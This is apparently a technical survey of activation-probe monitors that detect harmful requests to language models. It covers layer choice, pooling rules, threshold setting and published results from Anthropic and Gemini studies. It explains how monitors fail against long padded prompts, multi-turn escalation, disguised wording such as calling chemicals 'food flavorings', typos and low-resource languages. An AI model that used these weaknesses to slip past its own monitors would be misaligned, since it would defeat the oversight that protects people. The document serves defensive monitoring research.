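The table gives the parameter counts for Llama-3.3-70B (d = 8,192), where a single-layer probe has 8,193.

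| Method | Parameters | 5 layers | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Kd + 1 | 40,961 | 655,361 |
| Averaging | K(d + 1) | 40,965 | 655,440 |
| Learned weights on scores | K(d + 2) + 1 | 40,971 | 655,521 |
| Learned weights on vectors | d + K + 1 | 8,198 | 8,273 |

The last method is small because it uses the same direction at every layer. This is a serious restriction, since the direction that separates the classes changes from layer to layer.

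Unlike a single-layer probe, a probe on the concatenated activations of several layers can isolate what one layer added. If its weights are −w at one layer and +w at the next, everything the two activation vectors share cancels out, leaving only the second layer's contribution. The probe can therefore use a signal that one layer adds and a later layer removes. But it is also more likely to overfit. An all-layer probe can fit random labels on about 80 times as many conversations as a single-layer probe, so it needs a strong regularization penalty, a great deal of data, or both.

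Other designs add a non-linear classifier. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, describe SIREN, a harmful-content detector that reads all layers. It first trains a linear probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps only the coordinates with the largest weights. On Llama-3.2-1B, one setting kept 571 of about 32,700. It then multiplies each layer's coordinates by

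a(k) = [F(k) − F(min)] / [F(max) − F(min)]

where F(k) is the layer's F1 score on validation data, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small neural network classifies the result, and the whole detector has 14 million parameters on a model with 4 billion.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a small transformer to detect deception. It attends across tokens and then across six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the monitored model's depth. They also tested a simple average of separate probes at those layers, excluding any probe that fitted its training data poorly.

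### Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors

Before Anthropic published its all-layer probe, Cunningham and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier that reuse the model's computation, single-layer linear probes and a retrained copy of the model's final layers. The copy takes activations from partway through the network as input, so the earlier layers run only once for both the answer and the safety check.

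Every monitor was trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test set had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, plus 2,500 prompts from red-teamers (people who test a system's defences by trying to break them). Many of the harmless test prompts looked harmful, which made false alarms more likely than in ordinary traffic.

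The next table compares these monitors with separate classifiers built from smaller Claude models. It gives the compute each one uses as a percentage of the compute needed to run the largest model. The figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative.

| Monitor | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
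| Probe on each token, with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about bioweapons | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

The first two probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they pool token scores on a new prompt. The second smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the highest value. Pooling alone made a large difference, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the mean.

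Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. Loss on held-out data from the training distribution would also have been a poor predictor of how these monitors performed on unfamiliar test prompts, because the partly retrained models had much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on those prompts.

The results don't show how well any of these monitors would resist someone trying to evade it, because the red-teamers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these detectors. A retrained layer is also a more powerful classifier than a linear probe, so its success doesn't show how much a linear probe would gain from reading more layers.

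### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe that concatenates the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe reads the whole exchange, both the user's messages and the model's answer, and updates its score as the model writes. It monitors for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

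Two training changes adapt the probe to this task. The first averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alert. The second puts most of the training loss on the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe isn't penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a conversation that turns harmful later. Removing either change made the probe worse.

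The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. They set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

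This is the most direct evidence that a harmful-content monitor gains from reading more layers. The researchers call the improvement substantial, but they give a number only for the all-layer probe and show the results for fewer layers in a plot. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the comparison can't show whether an all-layer probe is harder to evade when an attacker targets it specifically.

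Anthropic's production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cascade that pairs a linear probe with a separate classifier. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The previous generation, which had no probe, had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if they occur independently, so the improvement could be partly luck. The results also reflect the whole system, so they don't isolate how much the extra layers contributed.

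### Why Gemini's single layer doesn't settle the question

Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without changing the layer, they more than halved the probe's overall error by changing its design, including how it combines tokens. A single-layer probe can therefore have a lot of room for improvement. They did not test whether reading more layers would have improved it further, and they list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

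The Gemini results and Anthropic's can't be compared directly because the two monitors have different tasks. The Gemini probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. They also read only the user's input, while Anthropic's probe can use the answer too. In one kind of attack on Anthropic's older system, users had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which is easier to recognise when the monitor reads both the instruction and the answer.

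The scores also measure different things. Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed at a fixed refusal rate, while Google DeepMind reports a weighted average of misses and false alarms over several datasets. A fair comparison would require training one-layer and all-layer versions of the same probe on the same model and data.

### How much other studies gained

Adding more layers often helps only slightly when a single layer is well chosen. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect false or unsupported answers. Their method, LayerMix, averages separate probes at the five layers with the highest cross-validation scores. The table gives the average AUROC over three models and three datasets.

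| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the five selected layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Learned attention across layers | 0.928 |

LayerMix gained 0.013 over the middle layer but only 0.002 over the best one. Its main benefit here was that it didn't require knowing the best layer in advance. Averaging all layers did worse than averaging five good ones, and the most elaborate method did worst. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so the results don't measure how any of these methods handle distribution shift.

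The five selected layers were usually next to each other, which may explain their small gain over the best single layer. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a larger gain from four layers spread between 60% and 85% of the depth of Llama-3.3-70B. Together they beat the best single layer by 0.011 AUROC on one hallucination dataset and 0.017 on another. But *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that concatenating three adjacent layers lowered a linear probe's average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956 under the same training settings.

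SIREN's gain on harmful content looks much bigger. Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN improved F1 by about 8 points over single-layer probes, whose scores peaked at around 79% in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. However, the single-layer probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier is a neural network, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier. Weighting the layers by validation score, rather than equally, added 1.3 points on each of two small models. Nearly half of that came from one dataset, OpenAI's moderation data.

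### Storage, computation and waiting time

Storage is the main practical cost of reading more layers, and it arises mostly during training. On Llama-3.3-70B, at two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB, at one layer

16,384 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, at all layers

Saving activations for 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes 13 terabytes for all 80 layers, 820 gigabytes for five layers and 164 gigabytes for one. A single conversation of a million tokens takes 1.3 terabytes for all 80 layers and 16 gigabytes for one. Even with one layer, Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit all their long-conversation activations in their accelerators' memory, and moving data in and out helped make training 22 times as expensive as on short conversations.

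Anthropic's researchers avoided the storage problem by recomputing activations during training. They found that moving saved activations in and out of memory took much longer than running the model again. They could also train several probes at once on each recomputed batch, which lets a team compare different sets of layers in one run.

A live monitor with a linear probe doesn't need to store the activations. After each layer, the software can compute w(k)·h(k), add it to a running total and discard the vector. The all-layer probe needs about 1.3 million arithmetic operations per token, while running a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 140 billion. Averaging the layers' scores, or combining them with learned weights, works the same way. A design that uses attention across layers has to keep the vectors, or a compressed form of them, until it has read them all.

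Reading an early layer saves little time. A probe at layer 31 of 80 can produce a score after about 39% of the pass through the network, but the model needs the remaining layers anyway to produce its first word, so a probe at the last layer adds almost no waiting time for the user. Stopping early saves computation only on prompts that the monitor blocks. If it blocks one prompt in a thousand, skipping the last 49 layers for those prompts saves about 0.06% of all prompt processing, assuming prompts are of similar length.

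The same is true while the model writes its answer. If each token took 20 milliseconds, for example, a probe on layer 31 would produce its score about 12 milliseconds before a probe on the last layer. That difference matters little when the probe also averages over 16 tokens, which would take 320 milliseconds to write. Cunningham and colleagues note that adding a question for the probe to read, or running a retrained layer, does take extra time.

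Reading only an early layer saves computation when the model runs just for monitoring, as when a team checks stored conversations or text from someone else's model. The team can stop the model at the layer the probe reads, which cuts computation by about 61% for layer 31 of 80. If the probe also reads the last layer, the team has to run the whole model and loses this saving.

### When several layers protect against a bad choice

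The usual argument for reading several layers is that a bad one will matter less if the others are good. This holds if the layers' probes make different mistakes. Suppose K equally good probes have scores with the same random spread σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ between its errors. The variance of their average score is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K]

As an invented example, suppose that the scores are normally distributed and that harmful conversations score three standard deviations above harmless ones on average. A single probe then has 75% recall at a 1% false positive rate. With five layers, averaging gives:

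| Correlation between the layers' errors | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0 | Almost 100% |

Adjacent layers share most of their activations, so probes on them probably make many of the same errors, which would put them near the top of this table. Probes on layers farther apart may catch more of each other's misses. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) describes features in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to harmful requests. At layer 7 they responded strongly to drugs and phishing, at layer 11 most strongly to phishing, and at layer 15 to malware, drugs and phishing. This suggests that probes on different layers could catch different requests, but the strength of a feature doesn't show which requests a trained probe would miss.

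Much of the information also appears to be redundant. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) describes a safety probe that uses scores from many layers. Adding structural features and measures of how the scores change from layer to layer corrected 108 of 23,481 predictions but made 62 correct ones wrong.

The argument fails when every layer's probe has learned the same shortcut, such as flagging short commands. A harmless short command then gets a high score at every layer, so the average is high too. Concatenating the layers' activations doesn't help either, because the shortcut still predicts the training labels.

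A shortcut can easily be readable throughout the network, since the residual stream carries early information forward. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on four Gemma 3 models reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers. The researchers were concerned that these probes were detecting differences between the system prompts, so they excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. Scores stayed above 0.996 in the remaining layers, but the prompt differences could also explain those scores. Agreement between probes at dozens of layers is therefore weak evidence that any of them detects deception.

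Weighting layers by their scores on familiar data can favour the wrong ones. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that layer 1 was the best layer for a harm probe on a Llama model, although layer 11 also had an AUROC of 1.000 on the training distribution. Probes at the earliest layers failed to generalise. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, the last layer performed about as well as the middle layer on familiar data but much worse after a shift. SIREN's formula would give such layers high weights if the validation data came from the same sources as the training data.

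A team can check whether probes at different layers make the same mistakes by comparing the harmful conversations each probe misses on a source left out of training. Data from the training sources won't work, because a shortcut that the probes share causes no mistakes there. In a hypothetical example, probes at two layers each miss 30 of 100 harmful conversations. If 27 of these are the same, flagging whenever either probe fires still misses 27. If only 9 are the same, it misses 9, although the team then has to raise the thresholds to bring false alarms back down, which loses some of the gain.

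If probes at different layers mostly miss the same examples, better training data or a different kind of monitor is more promising than more layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores were less correlated with a small text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with that small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. If the probes miss different examples, averaging the scores of probes at three to five well-separated layers from the plateau is a sensible first attempt, because it needs no training beyond the layer sweep. The team should compare this average with the best single layer on sources left out of training, and concatenate all layers only if it has enough varied data to train so many weights.

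## Testing on long, many-turn and disguised inputs

Public safety datasets consist mostly of short, single requests. Holding one out for testing changes the topic and wording of the test inputs but hardly changes their length, so a probe can pass a leave-one-source-out test without ever being run on a very long prompt or a conversation that turns harmful in its sixth message. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on both kinds of input. All their probes read the same middle layer, so the layer can't explain the differences in their results.

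### How the Gemini study divided its data

The table shows which kinds of input the researchers used to train, validate and test these cyberattack probes.

| Type of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | No | No | Yes |
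| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised attacks (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

Even the first row involves some distribution shift. The ordinary requests include real user traffic with personal information removed. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. The test set contained only coding requests, which were absent from the validation set.

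Security experts chose the short hard negatives, such as questions about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. In those that are attacks, a harmless or ambiguous discussion escalates until the user asks for something plainly malicious. The multi-turn hard negatives develop in a similar way but never become malicious.

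The researchers made long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, by surrounding short requests with code repositories. They put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the training data, so the researchers removed those and kept the other 436. Any long test set made by padding short requests needs the same check for overlap with the training data.

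The training set was small and uneven. Its published breakdown lists 1,928 short attacks and 1,206 ordinary requests, but only 41 multi-turn attacks.

### Errors by type of input

The next table gives the results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the text. The first three numeric columns show the share of attacks missed, and the last three show the share of harmless inputs flagged.

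| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Ordinary short requests | Long harmless prompts | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
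| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The six miss rates differ by at most about 5 percentage points on short attacks but range from 1.3% to 99.1% on long attacks. Testing only on short inputs would have revealed almost none of this difference.

The first two rows come close to a controlled test of pooling. Both linear probes were trained on the mean over all tokens, using the same data and layer, but the second uses the moving-average rule from Anthropic's 2025 study when it runs. That change cut misses on long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but made the probe flag three-quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives. The comparison isn't fully controlled because each version had its own threshold, chosen on short inputs by a method that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary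 traffic.

The two attention rows differ in training data instead. Adding long prompts cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took far more compute. The selected probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

Long inputs are also difficult for some classifiers that read the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55.4% of long attacks. Disguising attacks can also raise miss rates. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks in one of the two disguised sets.

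The ranking of the best probes is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. They used resampling to estimate how the result would vary if they repeated the whole process. The selected design beat both linear probes in every resample, but it beat another design, produced by an automated search, only 51% of the time. The 95% intervals around the overall error rates are wide, and the rates for each type of input have no error bars.

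Some test sets are also small. The paper gives no count for the multi-turn hard negatives, but nearly every published rate for them is a multiple of 1/61. The selected probe's false-alarm rate of 11.5% is probably seven false alarms in 61 conversations, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 22%.

### Why a mean hides a short harmful passage

Suppose that a conversation has 10,000 tokens, that 50 of them belong to a harmful request, and that the threshold is 0. The probe gives each harmful token a score of +4 and each of the other 9,950 a score of −2 (all numbers are invented). The mean is

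(50 × 4 + 9,950 × (−2)) / 10,000 = −1.97

A conversation with no harmful tokens would score −2. The probe detects every harmful token, but the monitor misses the request because the harmless tokens pull the mean down. With these scores, the mean rises above 0 only when more than a third of the tokens are harmful.

A lower threshold, such as −1.98, would catch this conversation, but it would only be useful if harmless conversations all had nearly the same mean. Differences in topic and style probably shift their means by far more than a few hundredths of a point.

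A rolling-window rule averages the scores over every run of, for example, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Any window inside the harmful passage averages +4, no matter how long the rest of the conversation is. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses ten-token windows, with learned weights for the tokens in each window.

Attention pooling averages over the whole input but can give suspicious tokens more weight. If each harmful token has 200 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens have about half the total weight, and the 10,000-token conversation scores about +1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 have only 1.1% of the weight, and the score falls to −1.93. This dilution may be why the plain attention probe did well on short attacks and badly on long ones.

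### What taking the maximum costs

A maximum gives every window in a harmless conversation a chance to cause a false alarm. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 for each window, and a conversation has 100,000 independent windows, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Longer inputs give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm, though the number of independent chances is smaller than the number of windows because windows overlap and neighbouring passages resemble each other. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for an input with 100,000 independent windows requires a false alarm chance of about 1 in 10 million per window. A set of short harmless conversations is unlikely to contain enough windows to measure a rate that low, so the data for setting the threshold needs to include long harmless inputs.

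Light smoothing could also explain part of the moving-average probe's high false positive rates. The moving average in the Gemini comparison gives half its weight to the newest token. If a single technical word scores +10 in text that otherwise scores −2, the moving average rises to +4, the same as for the harmful passage above. An unweighted ten-token window containing that word averages −0.8.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce false alarms caused by isolated keywords. Their probe averages scores over 16-token windows and then takes the mean of the eight highest averages, so that no single window decides the result. During training, they also penalise uneven scores on harmless conversations. However, successive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can come from the same short passage and provide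 less independent evidence than eight non-overlapping windows would.

They measured recall averaged over low false positive rates, as in Anthropic's earlier work. On chemical-weapons tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that emphasised the highest-scoring windows achieved 78.9%. Switching to the top eight windows raised this to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%. The standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, so these gains could largely be noise.

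The differences were much larger on a private set of conversations about biology. The new method scored 68.3% on Llama, while the next best probe scored 53.5%. A rolling-window attention probe modelled on Gemini's scored only 19.6%, although it had reached 93.4% on another biological test. The probes in this study read all layers, so a probe that reads more layers still needs a suitable pooling rule.

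No rule was best on every test. The plain mean was sometimes the best method on a more general set of high-stakes tests, where conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons tests. He and colleagues also report that their probe still performs worse on long professional discussions full of technical terms, where the suspicious words are not isolated.

### Whether another layer would help

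A new layer sweep is unlikely to fix dilution, because the same arithmetic applies to token scores from any layer. In the 10,000-token example, a better layer would have to raise each harmful token's score from +4 to more than +398 to bring the mean above 0. Changing the pooling rule fixes the problem using the scores the probe already produces.

The layer could matter even with a mean, because the language model's attention can copy traces of a harmful request into the vectors of later tokens, and may do this more at some layers than at others. If thousands of later tokens carry such a trace, the harmful share rises above 50 in 10,000. Kramár and colleagues did not vary the layer, so their results can't rule this out.

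Where the probe reads within a layer can matter too. When He and colleagues switched from the residual stream to the output of each layer's MLP, their scores on the chemical tests rose by 6.6 to 12 points, depending on the model. Their new pooling rule produced a smaller gain on the same tests.

A team can quickly diagnose missed conversations by plotting the token scores of a few of them. If the harmful passage scores high but the pooled score is low, the pooling rule caused the miss. If the harmful tokens score low, no pooling rule is likely to help, and the team should check the training data and the layer.

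To separate the effects of layer and pooling rule, a team can test every combination of several layers and several pooling rules on the same long inputs. Each combination needs its own threshold, set on long harmless prompts to give the same false positive rate. Here are invented recall figures for a 32-layer model on long attacks, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Layer | Mean | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
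| 16 | 5% | 82% |
| 24 | 9% | 85% |
| 30 | 4% | 60% |

Changing the pooling rule adds between 56 and 77 points, while changing the layer with mean pooling adds at most 5. But the choice of layer makes a 25-point difference when the probe pools over windows. A layer sweep with mean pooling would have missed that difference, so the sweep should use the monitor's pooling rule. Repeating the grid with long prompts in the training set would show how much of the problem better data can solve.

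This experiment needs little storage with linear probes, because the team has to save only each layer's token scores. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.3-70B, the scores from all 80 layers take up 16 megabytes at two bytes each, while the activations would take up 131 gigabytes. The team can then try any number of fixed pooling rules on the saved scores. Attention pooling needs more work, because the team has to train its weights.

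### Harm that builds up over several turns

Multi-turn attacks can evade a probe that averages its scores over all tokens, as long prompts can, because the harmless opening turns lower the average. They can also evade a probe that takes the maximum over short windows. If a user splits a harmful project into questions that each look acceptable, the harm may not be obvious in any ten-token window. Detection then depends on whether the language model has carried enough of the earlier conversation into its activations at the current tokens.

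This may be why the selected Gemini probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks but 26.3% of multi-turn ones. The moving-average probe missed 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it was close to flagging any extended discussion of security. The training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more examples is an obvious thing to try before changing the layer. That may not be enough, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also made many errors on these conversations.

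A test set should include harmless conversations with the same length, topic and number of turns as the attacks. Without them, a probe that has learned to flag long conversations about hacking would seem to have excellent recall.

### Deciding partway through an answer

Some monitors score an answer while the model is still writing it, so that they can stop harmful text before the user has all of it. These streaming monitors can use only the conversation up to the current token. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and list streaming monitoring as a gap in their work.

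The position of the harmful passage matters when a monitor checks the score during generation. Suppose the monitor stops the answer as soon as the mean score so far exceeds 0. If the 50 harmful tokens in the earlier example come first, the mean is +4 after 50 tokens, and the monitor stops the answer immediately. If they come last, the mean never rises above −1.97. Checking after every token turns any pooling rule into a maximum over time, so false alarms accumulate as they do with max pooling. The false positive rate should therefore be the share of harmless conversations with at least one flag.

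Attention pooling can also run on a stream with little computation. For each set of learned weights, the software keeps two running totals, one of the tokens' attention weights and one of those weights multiplied by the token scores. Kramár and colleagues point out that dividing the second total by the first gives the current score, so nothing from earlier tokens has to be recomputed.

Training is harder because the label usually covers a whole exchange, including any harmless opening. The loss described earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues use for Claude's probe, allows for this. It also penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, since a single flag blocks everything that follows.

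Smoothing delays the decision. With the scores used above, a 16-token average rises above 0 only after six harmful tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a 2025 streaming monitor with a related rule, which stops the answer once the monitor has detected a minimum number of harmful tokens. A higher minimum prevents some false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

Recall alone doesn't show how late a detector flags unsafe text. Jiao and colleagues took a detector trained on complete texts and reran it on longer and longer beginnings of each text. They measured recall at the point where annotators had marked the start of an unsafe passage, and again 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later. For a monitor meant to withhold dangerous instructions, a flag 256 tokens late may be of little use.

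Other designs try to flag harm before it appears in the text. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of how an answer will continue and smooths its score with a moving average. The monitor increased Qwen3-8B's average response time by 2.34% on 63 harmful prompts. That figure does not measure how often the warnings are right.

### Typing errors, other languages and figurative speech

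Ordinary users also write in ways that the training data may not cover. David and colleagues tested five ways of reading layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B on messages with typos. In one test, each message had about three typos, mostly near the end. In the other, which was deliberately extreme, every second word had a typo. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

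| Tokens the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, after a small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

With the layer fixed, the loss from the same errors ranged from 0.3 to 12 points. Averaging all tokens protected best against a few errors but worst against many. A more flexible classifier on the last token lost 12.5 points, no better than the linear one.

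For the probe that reads a single token, training on messages with random errors reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens and reading the activation at its end reduced the loss to 0.6 points. These results come from one layer of one model, so they don't show whether another layer would have been less sensitive.

A probe's measured performance in other languages depends heavily on the choice of harmless examples. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With AdvBench as the harmful set and Alpaca as the harmless one, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. On XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other, AUROC stayed above 0.96 in French, Spanish and Mandarin but fell to 0.79 in Telugu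 and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic.

Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts survived translation back into English about equally well, yet AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the two tests differed in both their harmful and harmless prompts, and XSTest supplied only 450 prompts. The paper also describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests" at one point, apparently by mistake.

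The two tests also used different layers, because the layer with the highest English AUROC was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Both English scores were close to perfect (1.000 and 0.997), so they are weak evidence about which layer would work best in Amharic. It would be worth comparing layers on Amharic data here.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, based on 23 languages, that models still represent harmfulness in languages with little training text but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda object that studies of this kind used harmless prompts that were too easy to tell apart from harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026) reports that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is weaker in lower-resource languages, but that a linear probe can still find it in all but the lowest-resource ones. If the probe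 still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in a language, a separate threshold for that language may be enough. If AUROC is low on hard negatives, the probe needs training data in that language.

The right window length for pooling also depends on the language. For each word of English text, Qwen's tokenizer uses about 1.1 tokens in a Mandarin translation and 8.2 in a Telugu one. A ten-token window therefore covers about nine English words' worth of text in Mandarin but little more than one in Telugu. A window length chosen on English conversations may be too short to smooth out a single alarming word in a language like Telugu.

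The earlier results on self-harm posts and XSTest suggest that figurative speech causes both misses and false alarms. If a metaphor for self-harm gets low scores on every token, neither the mean nor the maximum score will flag it. A useful test pairs figurative expressions of real danger with harmless idioms, both written by fluent speakers of each language the monitor covers.

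## Setting the threshold and measuring detection in live traffic

Unlike a test set, live traffic has no labels and very little harmful content, so a team can't compute recall just by letting the monitor run. The team can still control how many alarms the monitor raises and estimate how much harmful content the monitor misses.

### Why accuracy hardly moves when detection fails

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. In held-out data, the probe had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In live traffic, the false positive rate stays the same, but recall falls to 60% because users disguise their requests (all numbers are invented).

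| | Recall of 95% | Recall of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total flags | 10,094 | 10,059 |
| Accuracy | 98.9996% | 98.9961% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.94% | 0.60% |

The probe now misses eight times as many harmful exchanges, but its accuracy has fallen by only 0.0035 percentage points.

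A team that watches only the number of flags would probably miss the problem too, because the count drops by only 35. Chance alone would make a count of about 10,000 vary by about 100 between batches of one million exchanges.

If π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

For half the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false-positive rate f would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in 10,500 harmless exchanges. A held-out set with a few thousand harmless examples is too small to measure a rate that low.

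### Setting the threshold from an alarm budget

An alarm budget is the number of flags a team can accept in a given period. It is limited by how many innocent users the company is willing to interrupt if a flag blocks the answer, or by reviewers' time if a flag goes to a person. If reviewers can read 500 flagged exchanges a day and the service handles a million, the monitor can flag at most 0.05% of traffic.

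The team can find the matching threshold as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent exchanges from every product and language the monitor will cover, spread over several whole weeks.
2. Score them with the probe exactly as it will run, with the same read layer and pooling rule. If the monitor can stop an answer partway through, use the highest score the exchange reaches.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that 0.05% are above it. In a sample of 200,000 exchanges, that is the 101st-highest score.
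4. Read the 100 exchanges above the threshold.
5. Measure recall at this threshold on harmful test sets, with a separate result for each source.

The sample has to be large because only the highest scores determine the threshold. If 100 of 200,000 sampled exchanges score above the threshold, the monitor will probably raise between 410 and 610 alarms per million exchanges (a 95% range). If one of 2,000 does, the range is about 120 to 2,800. Both ranges assume that the exchanges are independent, but one user who sends the same template hundreds of times can account for most of the highest scores. Resampling whole users is therefore a safer way to compute the range.

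A random sample of real traffic will contain a few harmful exchanges, about 20 in 200,000 at the base rate above. They affect the false positive rate but not the alarm budget, which covers correct flags too. If 15 of the 100 exchanges above the threshold are harmful, the false positive rate is 85 in 199,980, or about 0.043%. This is the reason for the fourth step, which doesn't require anyone to label the other 199,900 exchanges.

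An overall false positive rate can hide a group of users who get most of the false alarms. Suppose a product for security engineers accounts for 5% of traffic and has a false positive rate of 0.8%, while the rate elsewhere is 0.01%. The overall rate is just under 0.05%, but about 80% of the false alarms come from that one product. A separate threshold for it would spread the alarms more evenly, but the probe would miss more attacks by its users.

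### Gemini's weights and what they imply

Instead of fixing a budget, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on their validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The validation data contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so the rule amounts to minimising

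(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

The weight for hard negatives did not affect the threshold. It affected only the test error, which the researchers used to compare classifiers.

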